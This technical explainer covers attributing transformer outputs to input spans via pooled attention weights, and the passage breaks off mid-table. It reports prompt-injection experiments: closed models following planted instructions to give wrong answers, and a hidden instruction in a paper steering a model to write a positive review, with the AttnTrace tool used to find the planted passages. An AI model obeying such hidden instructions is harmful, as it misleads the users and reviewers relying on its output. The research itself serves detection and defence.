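# Mean-pooled attention scores for attributing generated text to input spans in transformer models

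## What are attention weights, and what does attributing text to its input mean?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by passing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models build on it. Attention is the step that passes the information. At each position, the network computes a weight for every earlier position, and positions with larger weights usually contribute more to the result.

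Attribution by mean-pooled attention uses those weights to trace generated text to its source. When a model has written a sentence from a document, the method averages the sentence's attention weights across the network, combines them over each passage of the document, and reports the highest-scoring passage as the source. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses a version of this method to trace sentences in a clinical summary back to the doctor-patient conversation. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo et al., 2026) extends the idea to answers about audio and video, where the source may be a few seconds of sound or picture.

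### How a transformer computes an attention weight

The model receives its input as tokens, each a word or piece of a word (or a patch of an image or slice of audio) that it processes as one position. It converts each token into a long vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. In each layer, multiple attention units, called heads, run in parallel, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

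Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, so that vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The basic job of an attention head is to move information, which it does by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to the residual stream at another.

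The model generates text one token at a time. It uses the residual stream at the last position after the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. A mask stops each position from attending to later ones.

Within a head, each position has three shorter vectors, which the head computes from the residual stream with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To find the weight that the current position gives to an earlier one, the head compares the current position's query with the earlier position's key:

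weight = softmax(query · key / √d)

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each vector has d entries, and d was 64 in the original transformer. Softmax turns the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all the positions the head can read. Every attention weight therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one head at one position sum to 1.

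For a worked case, take a model that is summarising an invented news item of four sentences:

1. The museum in Berlin opened a new wing in March.
2. Berlin is the capital of Germany.
3. The wing cost 40 million euros.
4. Admission stays free until June.

The model writes "A museum in the German capital has opened a wing that cost 40 million euros." Suppose it has reached "a wing that cost" and is computing the next token. A real head would spread its weight over everything before that point, but we use only four tokens from sentence 3 so that the calculation can be done by hand. Let d be 4, so that √d is 2.

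| Earlier token | query · key | Divided by √d | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| wing | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.087 |
| cost | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.237 |
| 40 | 6 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.644 |
| Sum | | | 31.193 | 1.000 |

This head gives "40" about 64% of its weight. Without the division by √d, "40" would get 86%. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products grow with d, and very large ones make softmax's gradients, which drive training, almost vanish.

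The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. A value vector holds the information that the head copies from a position when it attends to it. If the four value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), with weights of 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644, the sum would be (2.20, 0.32). Another learned matrix converts this sum to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

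### Influence and support

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as scoring each part of the context by its importance in generating a statement. Each part is a span, a stretch of the input that counts as one candidate source, such as a sentence, a passage, an image or a second of video. The news item has four spans, and the task is to identify which of them the summary sentence came from.

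Saying that generated text "came from" an input span can mean that the span influenced the text, making the model more likely to write it, or that the span supports the text, giving a reader evidence that it is true. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative. Its contributive sources were documents in the training data, and *ContextCite* later applied the terms to text in the prompt. A person can judge support by comparing two texts, without access to the model, so a program that checks whether a passage implies a claim cannot show that the passage caused the model to make the claim, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out.

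For the words "cost 40 million euros", the two questions have the same answer. The model could not have learned the price of a new building in training, so sentence 3 both supplied the figure and supports it. If the model had misread the sentence and written "14 million euros", sentence 3 would still be the influence, but nothing in the document would support the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to want influence, because it leads a reader to the passage the model misread.

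Conversely, sentence 2 fully supports the words "the German capital" but may have had no influence on them. The fact appears many times in any large language model's training data, and the word "Berlin" in sentence 1 is enough for the model to produce it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply the same fact to citations. Their example is a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states it. The model may have taken the answer from the document. It may also have produced the answer from memory and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are identical either way, so a reader cannot tell from the text which happened. They therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal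 effect on it.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem extends beyond famous facts to any document that overlaps with the training data. Such overlap is common because search systems often retrieve from the same public sources that models train on. Their detector compares the model's internal vectors with and without the document. It responds to whether the document was in the training data, but they say this does not establish which source a particular sentence used.

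A model can also be wrong about which input affected its answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested this on 200 questions, each with a set of documents. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26% of the questions.

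Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether planted text could change a model's citations. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of an answer sentence into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set drawn from the web. The altered passage now contained part of the claim, so the result is stronger evidence that wording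 can change a citation than that the model hadn't used the passages it originally cited.

### Measuring influence by removal

If a span influenced an output, then the output should become less likely without it. The removal test puts a number on this. The tester keeps the model's output fixed, hides one span, runs the model over the same words again and records how far their log-probability falls:

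drop = log P(output, given the full input) − log P(output, given the input without the span)

Suppose the model gave the token "40" a probability of 0.80 given the whole news item, and 0.02 with sentence 3 hidden. The drop in natural log probability is −0.22 − (−3.91) = 3.69. If hiding sentence 2 lowers the probability of "German capital" only from 0.90 to 0.85, the drop is 0.06, so sentence 2 had almost no influence on that phrase even though it supports it. Logarithms are convenient because the drops for single tokens add up to the drop for the whole sentence.

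Researchers hide spans in different ways. The *ContextCite* experiments delete the tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tokens in place but sets their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, in every layer and head, so that their weights become zero. The OmniTrace experiments (Yan and colleagues) replace the span with empty content of the same length, such as silence, black frames or blank tokens, because deleting a second of audio would shift everything after it. All of these methods give the model an input unlike those it normally receives, and Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes warn that its behaviour on such inputs may not reflect its normal operation.

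The test also underestimates the importance of spans that carry the same information. Hiding either of two such spans leaves the other, so both drops are small even though the model depended on the pair. Video is an obvious example, since one second looks much like the next.

Hiding almost any text lowers the summary's log-probability somewhat, so a drop means little without a baseline. Lift is the drop when the tester hides the top-ranked spans minus the drop when the tester hides the same number of random spans. If hiding the top-ranked sentence lowers the log-probability by 0.50 per token on average, and hiding a random sentence lowers it by 0.15, the lift is 0.35. A method that ranked spans at random would have an expected lift of zero.

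Lift is one way to measure faithfulness, which is how well an attribution matches what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and treats a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome, because readers have no reason to suspect it. For example, naming sentence 2 as the source of "the German capital" would look right to readers, but the model might not have used that sentence. There is no single agreed measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent, including the drop after removing the top-ranked parts and the drop after keeping only those parts. A ranking can do well on the first and poorly on the second, for instance when the output needs several spans together.

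### Other ways to attribute, and the appeal of attention

Reading attention competes with four other approaches:

- Self-citation asks the model to name its sources, which is cheap, but the citation is itself generated text.
- Embedding similarity uses a separate model to turn the output and each span into vectors and picks the closest span, whether or not the generating model used it.
- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output's probability would respond to a small change in each input token, at the price of a backward pass through the network.
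- Removal methods hide spans, singly or in random groups, and measure the drops directly, which in the OmniTrace experiments took between 16 and 41 extra runs of the model per question.

Using attention seems to require less computation than these methods. The model already computes the weights to write the sentence, and Yan and colleagues observe in their clinical work that software then routinely discards them. Saving them takes memory but no further run of the model. However, fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full table of weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore recalculated the weights they needed, and their attributions still took less than half the time of a single run of the model.

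Attention weights are also easy to read as credit, because each head's weights sum to one and the share on a sentence looks like a percentage. The original transformer paper suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, though researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights explain a model's output. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer produces 1,152 attention weights for every pairing of a generated token with an input token. Mean pooling replaces these weights with their average.

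## How does the method compute which span was attended to?

The method starts with one attention weight for every combination of output token, layer, head and source token, and reduces these to a short list of source sentences for each output sentence. ClinTrace, a clinical system by Yan and colleagues, does this with averages, sums and a vote, and needs no training. They ran it on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which summarised doctor-patient conversations and radiology reports.

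### From attention weights to cited sentences

Let the model have L layers with H heads each. The source document has N tokens in M sentences, and the model writes T output tokens.

A rule-based splitter divides the document into sentences, which serve as the spans, and assigns each token to the sentence that contains it. If the input includes an image, its patches are adjacent in the sequence and together count as one more span. The method ignores attention to anything outside these spans, such as the instruction to summarise the document. Without this restriction, other text in the prompt can receive most of the attributions. In the OmniTrace work on video questions, Yan and colleagues traced each output token to the single position with the most attention. When they considered every position in the prompt, that position was in the text of the question about 98% of the time.

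The method records the attention weight A(t, l, h, i) that head h in layer l gives to source token i while the model generates output token t. For T output tokens, L layers, H heads and N source tokens, these weights form a T × L × H × N array.

**Average over layers and heads.** This gives the pooled attention from output token t to source token i:

a(t, i) = 1/(L × H) × the sum of A(t, l, h, i) over all layers l and heads h

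Averaging shrinks the array to T × N. Yan and colleagues say they average to reduce noise. One head may follow grammar while another follows position, and they expect the average to estimate relevance more steadily than any single head.

**Sum within each source sentence.** The span score of source sentence j for output token t is

s(t, j) = the sum of a(t, i) over all tokens i in sentence j

which leaves a T × M array. The result, s(t, j), is the average share of a head's attention that falls on sentence j. In practice the shares are small. In the four examples that Yan and colleagues print, the winning source sentence holds on average only 1.5% to 3.5% of an output token's attention. One of those sources is a radiology report of four sentences, so the whole report can have received at most about 14%. Everything else went to the instruction, the formatting tokens and the summary written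 so far.

**Take the maximum.** Each output token votes for the source sentence with the highest span score:

winner(t) = the j for which s(t, j) is largest

(ClinTrace also keeps the size of the winning score, from which it computes a "groundedness" score for flagging doubtful sentences.)

**Count the votes.** For each output sentence, ClinTrace keeps every source sentence that won at least a share τ of the tokens:

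sources = every j for which (tokens that voted for j) / (tokens in the output sentence) ≥ τ

The threshold τ lets the method return more than one source when a generated sentence combines several facts. In one radiology example, the source reports that fluid around the right lung has decreased and, in the next sentence, that fluid around the left lung is unchanged. The model merged the two into "Pleural effusions stable or decreased", and Yan and colleagues describe its attention as split between both sentences. Selecting only the sentence with the most votes would have omitted half of the evidence. The rule can return at most 1/τ sources, and it returns none if the votes are too scattered for any sentence to reach the threshold.

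ClinTrace applies an extra test to images, separate from the vote. It adds up each output token's pooled attention to all the image patches, averages these totals over the output sentence, and cites the image if the average reaches a second threshold.

The next table shows the size of the data at each step for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads that generates 500 tokens from an 8,000-token source containing 400 sentences.

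| After this step | Array | Numbers to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | T × L × H × N | 4.1 billion |
| Averaging over layers and heads | T × N | 4 million |
| Summing within source sentences | T × M | 200,000 |
| Taking the maximum | T | 500 |

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one layer with two heads, and its source is a museum sign that reads "The wing opened. Admission free." We ignore the full stops to keep the table small, so sentence 1 has three tokens and sentence 2 has two. The model writes the headline "Free wing". The last column shows the attention to tokens outside the source.

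| Output token | Head | The | wing | opened | Admission | free | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Free | 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Free | mean | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| wing | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| wing | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| wing | mean | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.30 |

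For the output token "Free", sentence 1 scores 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.30 and sentence 2 scores 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, so the token counts as a vote for sentence 2. With head 2 alone, sentence 1 would have scored higher, by 0.40 to 0.20. For "wing", sentence 1 scores 0.55 and sentence 2 scores 0.15, so this token counts as a vote for sentence 1.

Half of the tokens are attributed to each source sentence. If τ is 0.5 or less, ClinTrace cites both sentences for the headline. If τ is 0.6, it cites neither. Real output sentences have more tokens, so a small change in τ rarely has such a large effect, but the threshold still determines how many sources a reader sees.

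### Three places to pool

ClinTrace combines numbers in three places: across heads and layers, across the tokens of a source span, and across the tokens of an output sentence. When Yan and colleagues call their attention "mean-pooled", they mean only the heads and layers. Others average in all three places. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, trace a model's answer back to malicious text that an attacker has planted in its input. They compare their own method with a simple baseline, which they call direct average attention:

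score of span C = 1/(|C| × |Y| × L × H) × the sum of A(t, l, h, i) over all tokens i in C, all tokens t in the output Y, all layers and all heads

Here |C| and |Y| are the numbers of tokens in the span and in the output. For the headline, the formula first adds up each sentence's scores for the two output tokens, giving 0.85 for sentence 1 and 0.55 for sentence 2. It then divides each sum by the number of output tokens, two, and by the number of tokens in the sentence, giving 0.142 and 0.138.

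Of the four divisors, only |C| can change the ranking, because spans differ in length, while |Y|, L and H are the same for every span. In the example, dividing by |C| removes nearly all of sentence 1's lead. Two papers can therefore both report "average attention" but rank the same spans differently if only one of them divides by |C|.

The choices differ from one method to the next:

| Method | Heads and layers | Tokens of a span | Output tokens |
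|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace, by Yan and colleagues | mean over all | sum | vote with a threshold |
| Direct average attention, by Wang and colleagues | mean over all | mean | mean |
| OmniTrace, by Yan and colleagues | mean over the last third of the layers | sum | sum |
| AT2, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues | weighted sum, one learned weight per head | sum | mean |
| vStream, by Kang and colleagues | weighted sum, one learned weight per head | mean | mean |

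AT2 is the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, and vStream is a system that traces a model's reasoning to regions of an image. Both first pool attention over the span and the output, separately for each head. This gives each span an L × H array of features, which the learned weights then combine.

Sums and means give the same result in any order, so a programmer can start with whichever one shrinks the data fastest. But the maximum in ClinTrace has to be taken after pooling over heads and span tokens and before counting over output tokens. It discards the margin by which each output token's top span won. In the headline example, the vote is a tie even though sentence 1 receives much more attention in total.

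### Memory and fast attention kernels

The 4.1 billion weights in the earlier example take up 8.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, about half as much as the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. Implementations avoid storing them all by pooling at every step. Each output token produces 32 × 32 × 8,000 weights, which take up about 16 megabytes. Averaging them immediately over layers and heads leaves 16 kilobytes per token, or 8 megabytes for the whole output.

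A naive program that requests attention weights can run out of memory before the model has written a word, because the first arrays returned have an entry for every pair of prompt tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, this widely used software library returns one entry per generated token, each with one array per layer, of size batch × heads × generated length × sequence length. A post on the company's forum, *Understanding attention output from generate method in GPT model*, gives a small example. GPT-2, which has 12 heads per layer, continued the four-token prompt "The dog is running" by two tokens. The arrays for the first new token had the size 1 × 12 × 4 × 4, and those for the second had the size 1 × 12 × 1 × 5.

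The first step is larger because the model processes the entire prompt at once and the library returns a row of weights for every prompt token. Afterwards the model reuses the stored keys and values and computes only one new row per step. Attribution uses only the last row of the first array, which leads to the first output token. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 32 × 32 heads, the full first step produces 65.5 billion weights, or 131 gigabytes, sixteen times as much as the rest of the output. A simple fix is to process the prompt up to its last token without recording weights, then turn recording on for that token.

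Fast attention kernels cause a different problem because they don't write the attention weights to main memory. A kernel is a routine that runs on the graphics processor, and FlashAttention is the best-known one for attention. The processor calculates faster than it can move data to and from its main memory, so FlashAttention loads small blocks of queries, keys and values, one at a time, into the much faster memory on the chip. The sum in the softmax is complete only after the last block, so the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running sum, corrects its partial result as it goes, and writes only the finished output to main memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that FlashAttention is two to four times as fast as standard attention, produces the same numerical output, and uses memory that grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

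Because FlashAttention leaves no table of weights behind, attribution software has to recompute them, and it can do so exactly. *DART* (2026), a paper on processing long texts, gives the formula that FlashAttention itself relies on when it needs the weights again in training:

weight = e^(score − log of the softmax sum)

This calculation uses only queries and keys, not value vectors or feed-forward networks, and attribution requires it only for the output tokens' rows. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128-dimensional keys, computing one output token's rows over 8,000 source tokens takes about 1 billion multiplications. Generating the token takes roughly 8 billion, not counting attention.

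Timings by Cohen-Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. On Llama-3.1-8B, recalculating the attention weights was more than eight times as fast as the backward pass that gradient methods need. The timing assumes that the vectors entering each layer are already available, which requires saving them or running the model again. In OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues generate text with the fast routine and recompute one row per head at each step, only in the last third of the layers. The recomputed rows differed from the library's own attention weights by at most 0.0000002, and the generated text was identical.

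Kang and colleagues instead use ordinary attention in the layers where text tokens attend to the image, and FlashAttention where only text is involved. They also pool over each reasoning step as soon as the model completes it, store the attention weights at two bytes each, and prioritize layers 11 to 20, which contributed most in their tests.

ClinTrace never runs the model again, but enabling attention output usually means giving up the fast kernel, along with its speed and memory savings, unless the software recomputes the attention rows separately. This qualifies the statement by Yan and colleagues that ClinTrace has no inference overhead "beyond enabling attention output".

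### Reading during generation or afterwards

ClinTrace and OmniTrace read the attention weights while the model is writing, so the sources can be ready as soon as a sentence ends. Kang and colleagues hand the attention arrays to a background process, which scores one reasoning step while the model writes the next. In their tests on four models, plain averaged attention took about 0.02 seconds per ten generated tokens, while a method that calculates gradients with respect to the image's pixels took 2.5 to 3.1 seconds.

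Wang and colleagues instead replay the finished text. They join the instruction, the documents and the answer into one sequence and run the model over it once, which yields the attention rows for all output tokens together. This requires no changes to the generating software, and an investigator can do it long after the answer was generated, and only for answers that look suspicious. On one 80-gigabyte processor, direct average attention took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per answer when the input was 50 retrieved passages, and 1.9 to 3.3 seconds for documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words. Hiding each passage in turn took 19 to 464 seconds on the same inputs.

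Replay uses a lot of memory because a straightforward implementation recomputes a row of attention weights for every input token. Wang and colleagues needed 74.8 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-8B with an input of 30,000 tokens. At that length, the attention weights take up 58 gigabytes for one layer and would take up 1.8 terabytes for all 32, so a program can stay within 74.8 gigabytes only by discarding most of them as it runs. AttnTrace itself needed 39.9 gigabytes because it runs the model on random selections of 40% of the passages. It repeats this 30 times, which raises the time per answer to between 6 and 44 seconds.

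Rounding can make a replay differ from the original computation, even with the same model and input. Yan and colleagues checked how often the replay's most probable token matched the token the model had written. The two matched at 97% to 98% of positions for MiniCPM-o 4.5, but at only 81% to 88% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The mismatch was caused by the low numerical precision of the original generation. When the researchers generated a sample of answers at higher precision, the replay matched completely. They did not compare the attention weights themselves in this test, but the mismatch is a reason to prefer weights saved during generation over replayed weights when both are available.

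Implementations can also differ by one position in which attention row they assign to a token. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so the row that helped produce "wing" in the headline is the one at the position of "Free". Software that saves weights during generation pairs each row with the token it helped produce. The formula in *AttnTrace* instead uses the row at the output token's own position, which helps predict the next token. The choice hardly matters for a whole sentence, because the two conventions share all rows but one, but it can change the attended source for a single word, such as a name or a price.

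### Reading a different model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models through an interface that returns text but no attention weights. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that OmniTrace does not apply to such models. Wang and colleagues instead run the input and the closed model's answer through Llama-3.1-8B and use Llama's attention weights.

The AttnTrace paper tested Llama as a substitute reader on long documents with planted instructions. Each document contained three copies of a sentence telling the model to answer a certain question with a certain wrong answer. For the cases where the model obeyed, AttnTrace picked the five passages with the highest scores. These five included 92% of the planted passages for answers by GPT-5, and between 87% and 92% across six closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This was only slightly below the 93% for answers that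 Llama had written itself.

In another case, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. GPT-4o-mini strongly recommended acceptance. Llama then processed the 18,350-word paper together with the review. After 36 seconds, the top-ranked passage was the one with the hidden instruction.

These results show that a small open model can find the passage related to an answer. They don't show that the closed model read that passage, because Llama would produce the same ranking for the same words no matter who wrote them. Llama's attention would still have pointed to the hidden instruction if a human reviewer had written an identical review without noticing it.

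The planted-instruction test provides separate evidence about what the closed model, GPT-5, used. GPT-5 never gave the wrong answers when the documents contained no planted text, and gave them in 60% of cases when they did. After the researchers removed the five passages that AttnTrace had picked, the rate fell to zero. This removal links the passages to GPT-5's behaviour, while Llama's attention only supplied the candidates.

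There is no such guarantee for ordinary text. For the words "the German capital", a substitute may well attend to sentence 2 of the museum article even if the closed model relied on memory. The closed model may also have received a system prompt, or written hidden reasoning, that the substitute never processes. A user who can run the closed model again can delete the suspected passage and check whether the answer changes. Otherwise, the user can treat the substitute's choice only as a place to look for relevant evidence.

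## Does it matter whether weights are summed, averaged, maximised or counted as votes?

Different pooling rules can name different sources from the same attention weights. Suppose a model has just produced one output token, and averaging over heads and layers leaves these weights on three spans of the input:

| Span | Pooled attention on its tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.15 | **0.05** | 0.10 |
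| B | eight tokens with 0.025 each | **0.20** | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.14, and five tokens with 0.005 each | 0.165 | 0.0275 | **0.14** |

By the sum, the attended source is B. By the mean it is A, and by the maximum it is C.

The sum is the span's share of an average head's attention, while the mean is the average attention each of its tokens receives. The maximum depends only on the token with the largest weight, which can help when the model copies a single word. If the output token is the price "40", a large weight on "40" in the source may be more informative than the small weights on the words around it.

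### Votes and averages over an output sentence

The rule for combining output tokens can reverse a result too. Suppose an output sentence has five tokens, and source sentences P and Q compete for it:

| Output tokens | Span score of P | Span score of Q | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens, each | 0.06 | 0.05 | P |
| Two tokens, each | 0.01 | 0.20 | Q |
| Average over all five | 0.04 | 0.11 | |

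P wins the vote by three to two, but Q's average is almost three times as high. A vote ignores margins, which protects the result from one or two output tokens with extreme scores but also gives "the" and "of" as much weight as a name or a number. The disagreement matters less if the method can return several sources. ClinTrace, for example, would cite both P and Q at any threshold τ up to 0.4.

In the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues kept the vote but tried to restore some of the lost information. They weighted each vote by the winning span score, counted nouns and numerals more than function words, and favoured sources that won several output tokens in a row. Weighting by the span score alone would give P a score of 3 × 0.06 = 0.18 and Q a score of 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so Q would win.

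They then removed one refinement at a time and compared the cited sources with labels from another AI model, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. For text sources, F1 was 75.7 with all the refinements and between 70.9 and 76.7 with one removed. For images, it fell from 76.6 to about 20 whichever refinement they removed. Because the drop was nearly the same each time, it is hard to attribute to any particular refinement. The revised version of October 2026 scores spans by summed attention and keeps the vote only for comparison.

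The best way to combine output tokens can also depend on the model. For ClinTrace's groundedness score, Yan and colleagues tested several ways to combine the highest span scores of a sentence's tokens. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, the mean gave 0.77 and the maximum 0.73. For the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, the maximum gave 0.59 and the mean only 0.52. The headline results use the better rule for each model, chosen on the same data, so they somewhat overstate how well a rule picked in advance would do.

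If a rule includes a maximum, the order of the steps matters as well. *InfoMem* (2026), a paper on training models that use a memory to process long inputs, defines a score that takes the maximum over context tokens for each answer token and then averages these maxima. Suppose the first of two output tokens gives an attention weight of 0.10 to "wing" and nothing to "March", and the second does the reverse. The average of the maxima is 0.10. Averaging over the output tokens first gives each word 0.05, so the maximum is 0.05. Taking the maximum first therefore suits an output sentence that draws several details from one span.

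### The effect of span length

Summing the weights favours long spans, while averaging them favours short ones. Both biases can arise from the same pattern of attention. Wang and colleagues observe that attention on a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops. For example, suppose two sentences of 5 and 50 tokens are both unrelated to the output. Each has a full stop with a weight of 0.02, and every other token has a weight of 0.001.

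| Sentence | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.024 | 0.0048 |
| 50 tokens | 0.069 | 0.0014 |

The long sentence scores almost three times as high as the short one when the weights are summed. When they are averaged, the short sentence scores more than three times as high as the long one, because the full stop's high weight is averaged with those of fewer ordinary tokens.

Yan and colleagues measured both biases on questions about documents, where the candidate sources were quoted passages and images of very different sizes. For each question, they computed the rank correlation between a source's score and its number of tokens. The correlation is +1 if sources with more tokens always score higher and −1 if they always score lower. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

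| Ranking | Correlation with size | Size of the top quote, relative to the average | Images among the top-ranked quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed attention | +0.51 | 1.94 | 59% |
| Mean attention per token | −0.60 | 0.44 | 11% |
| Hiding one quote at a time | +0.09 | 1.62 | 48% |
| ContextCite | +0.14 | 1.65 | 52% |
| Human-marked evidence | +0.25 | 1.85 | 67% |

Hiding one quote at a time (leave-one-out) measures influence directly, and its scores have almost no correlation with quote size. Summed and mean attention are therefore biased to a similar degree, the sum towards large quotes and the mean towards small ones. But the mean does much worse at the top of the ranking, which is usually the only part an investigator looks at. The most influential quote is on average 1.62 times the usual size. Summed attention selects quotes moderately larger than that, while the mean selects quotes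 less than half the usual size and rarely ranks an image near the top.

Summing weights does not always produce a length bias. When Yan and colleagues trained a version of OmniTrace to weight the heads unequally, the correlation with size fell to +0.08.

The difference also appears in removal tests. Yan and colleagues computed the lift for whole responses, hiding the two top-ranked quotes, and separately for single sentences. The voting method in this table traces each output token to the position with the most attention and then filters the votes.

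| Model | Response: sum | Response: mean | Response: vote | Sentence: sum | Sentence: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.348 | 0.224 | 0.346 | 0.375 | 0.286 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.316 | 0.240 | 0.323 | 0.448 | 0.381 |

Replacing the sum with the mean reduced the lift by 15% to 36% for the two Qwen models. For MiniCPM-o, the mean did reliably better than the sum on single sentences but no better on whole responses. The sum is therefore a reasonable default for documents that mix text and images, though it is not better for every model.

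Summing and averaging rank spans in the same order if all spans have the same number of tokens. Seconds of video and passages of a fixed number of words come close to this. Sentences and paragraphs vary more in length, so a simple check is to compute both scores. If the same span ranks first by both, its length is unlikely to be the reason. If a long span ranks first by the sum but far lower by the mean, its total may come from small weights on many tokens, as span B's did.

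### Which parts of the prompt should compete?

A prompt usually contains more than the document. It may also include a system prompt, the user's question, a list of answer options, and template tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. In the revised version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues exclude all of these from the candidate sources. Readers of an attribution want to know where in the document or video an answer came from, and learning that the answer is related to the question doesn't help them.

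Including the question among the candidate sources can make the result useless. The video test described earlier attributed about 98% of the output tokens to the question text. A rule that picks the single strongest position can do this even when the video receives more attention overall. Suppose 3,000 video tokens share 0.30 of an output token's attention, and 20 question tokens share 0.06. The video receives five times as much attention in total, but its tokens average only 0.0001 each, while the question tokens average 0.003. The strongest single position is therefore likely to be in the question.

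Single positions are also a poor guide to which second of a video is relevant. In the OmniTrace tests, votes based on the strongest position had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52 on video, at or barely above chance. Summed attention reached 0.60, which is still weak. A second of video can occupy hundreds of tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture, so its relevance may show up as slightly higher attention on many of them. If 200 tokens in a relevant second have attention of 0.0003 each and 200 in an irrelevant second have 0.0002 each, the sums are 0.06 and 0.04. If one token in the irrelevant second had 0.005 instead, that second's sum would rise only to about 0.045, but it would get the vote because it contains the strongest position.

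On documents, however, the vote matched the sum for both Qwen models, as the lift table shows. On audio, its lift was almost the same as the sum's for these two models, but for MiniCPM-o it was 0.020, compared with 0.143 for the sum. A rule that works on text or on one model therefore needs retesting before use on another medium or model.

Answer options raise a problem similar to the one the question raises. In the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues treated the options of multiple-choice questions as candidate sources. On 200 questions about images, the option the model had chosen received the most attribution in 93.8% of cases, which they took as strong evidence that the method follows the model's decision. But the model's answer repeats the chosen option, and a model that is copying words is likely to attend to those words. The result shows that the method can find copied text,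 but not which part of the image led the model to that option.

Different kinds of source can also need separate treatment. In OmniTrace, a second of video does not compete with a second of sound for attribution, and ClinTrace likewise excludes images from the vote between sentences.

A method that excludes parts of the prompt cannot identify them as the source. Suppose a user asks "Why did the museum close in March?" about an article that says the museum opened a new wing. If the model repeats the false claim that the museum closed, the claim came from the question. A method that considers only the article will still rank the article's sentences and may cite the one about March. Software can catch such cases by showing the question's share of attention separately, without making the question a candidate for citation.

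### Cutting the input into longer or shorter units

Even with a fixed set of candidates and a fixed rule, the result depends on where one span ends and the next begins. Sums are additive, so the score of a four-second unit is exactly the total of the scores of its four seconds. The top-ranked unit can still change. Take eight seconds of video with these summed scores:

| Seconds | Scores of the single seconds | Score as one unit |
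|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.16 |

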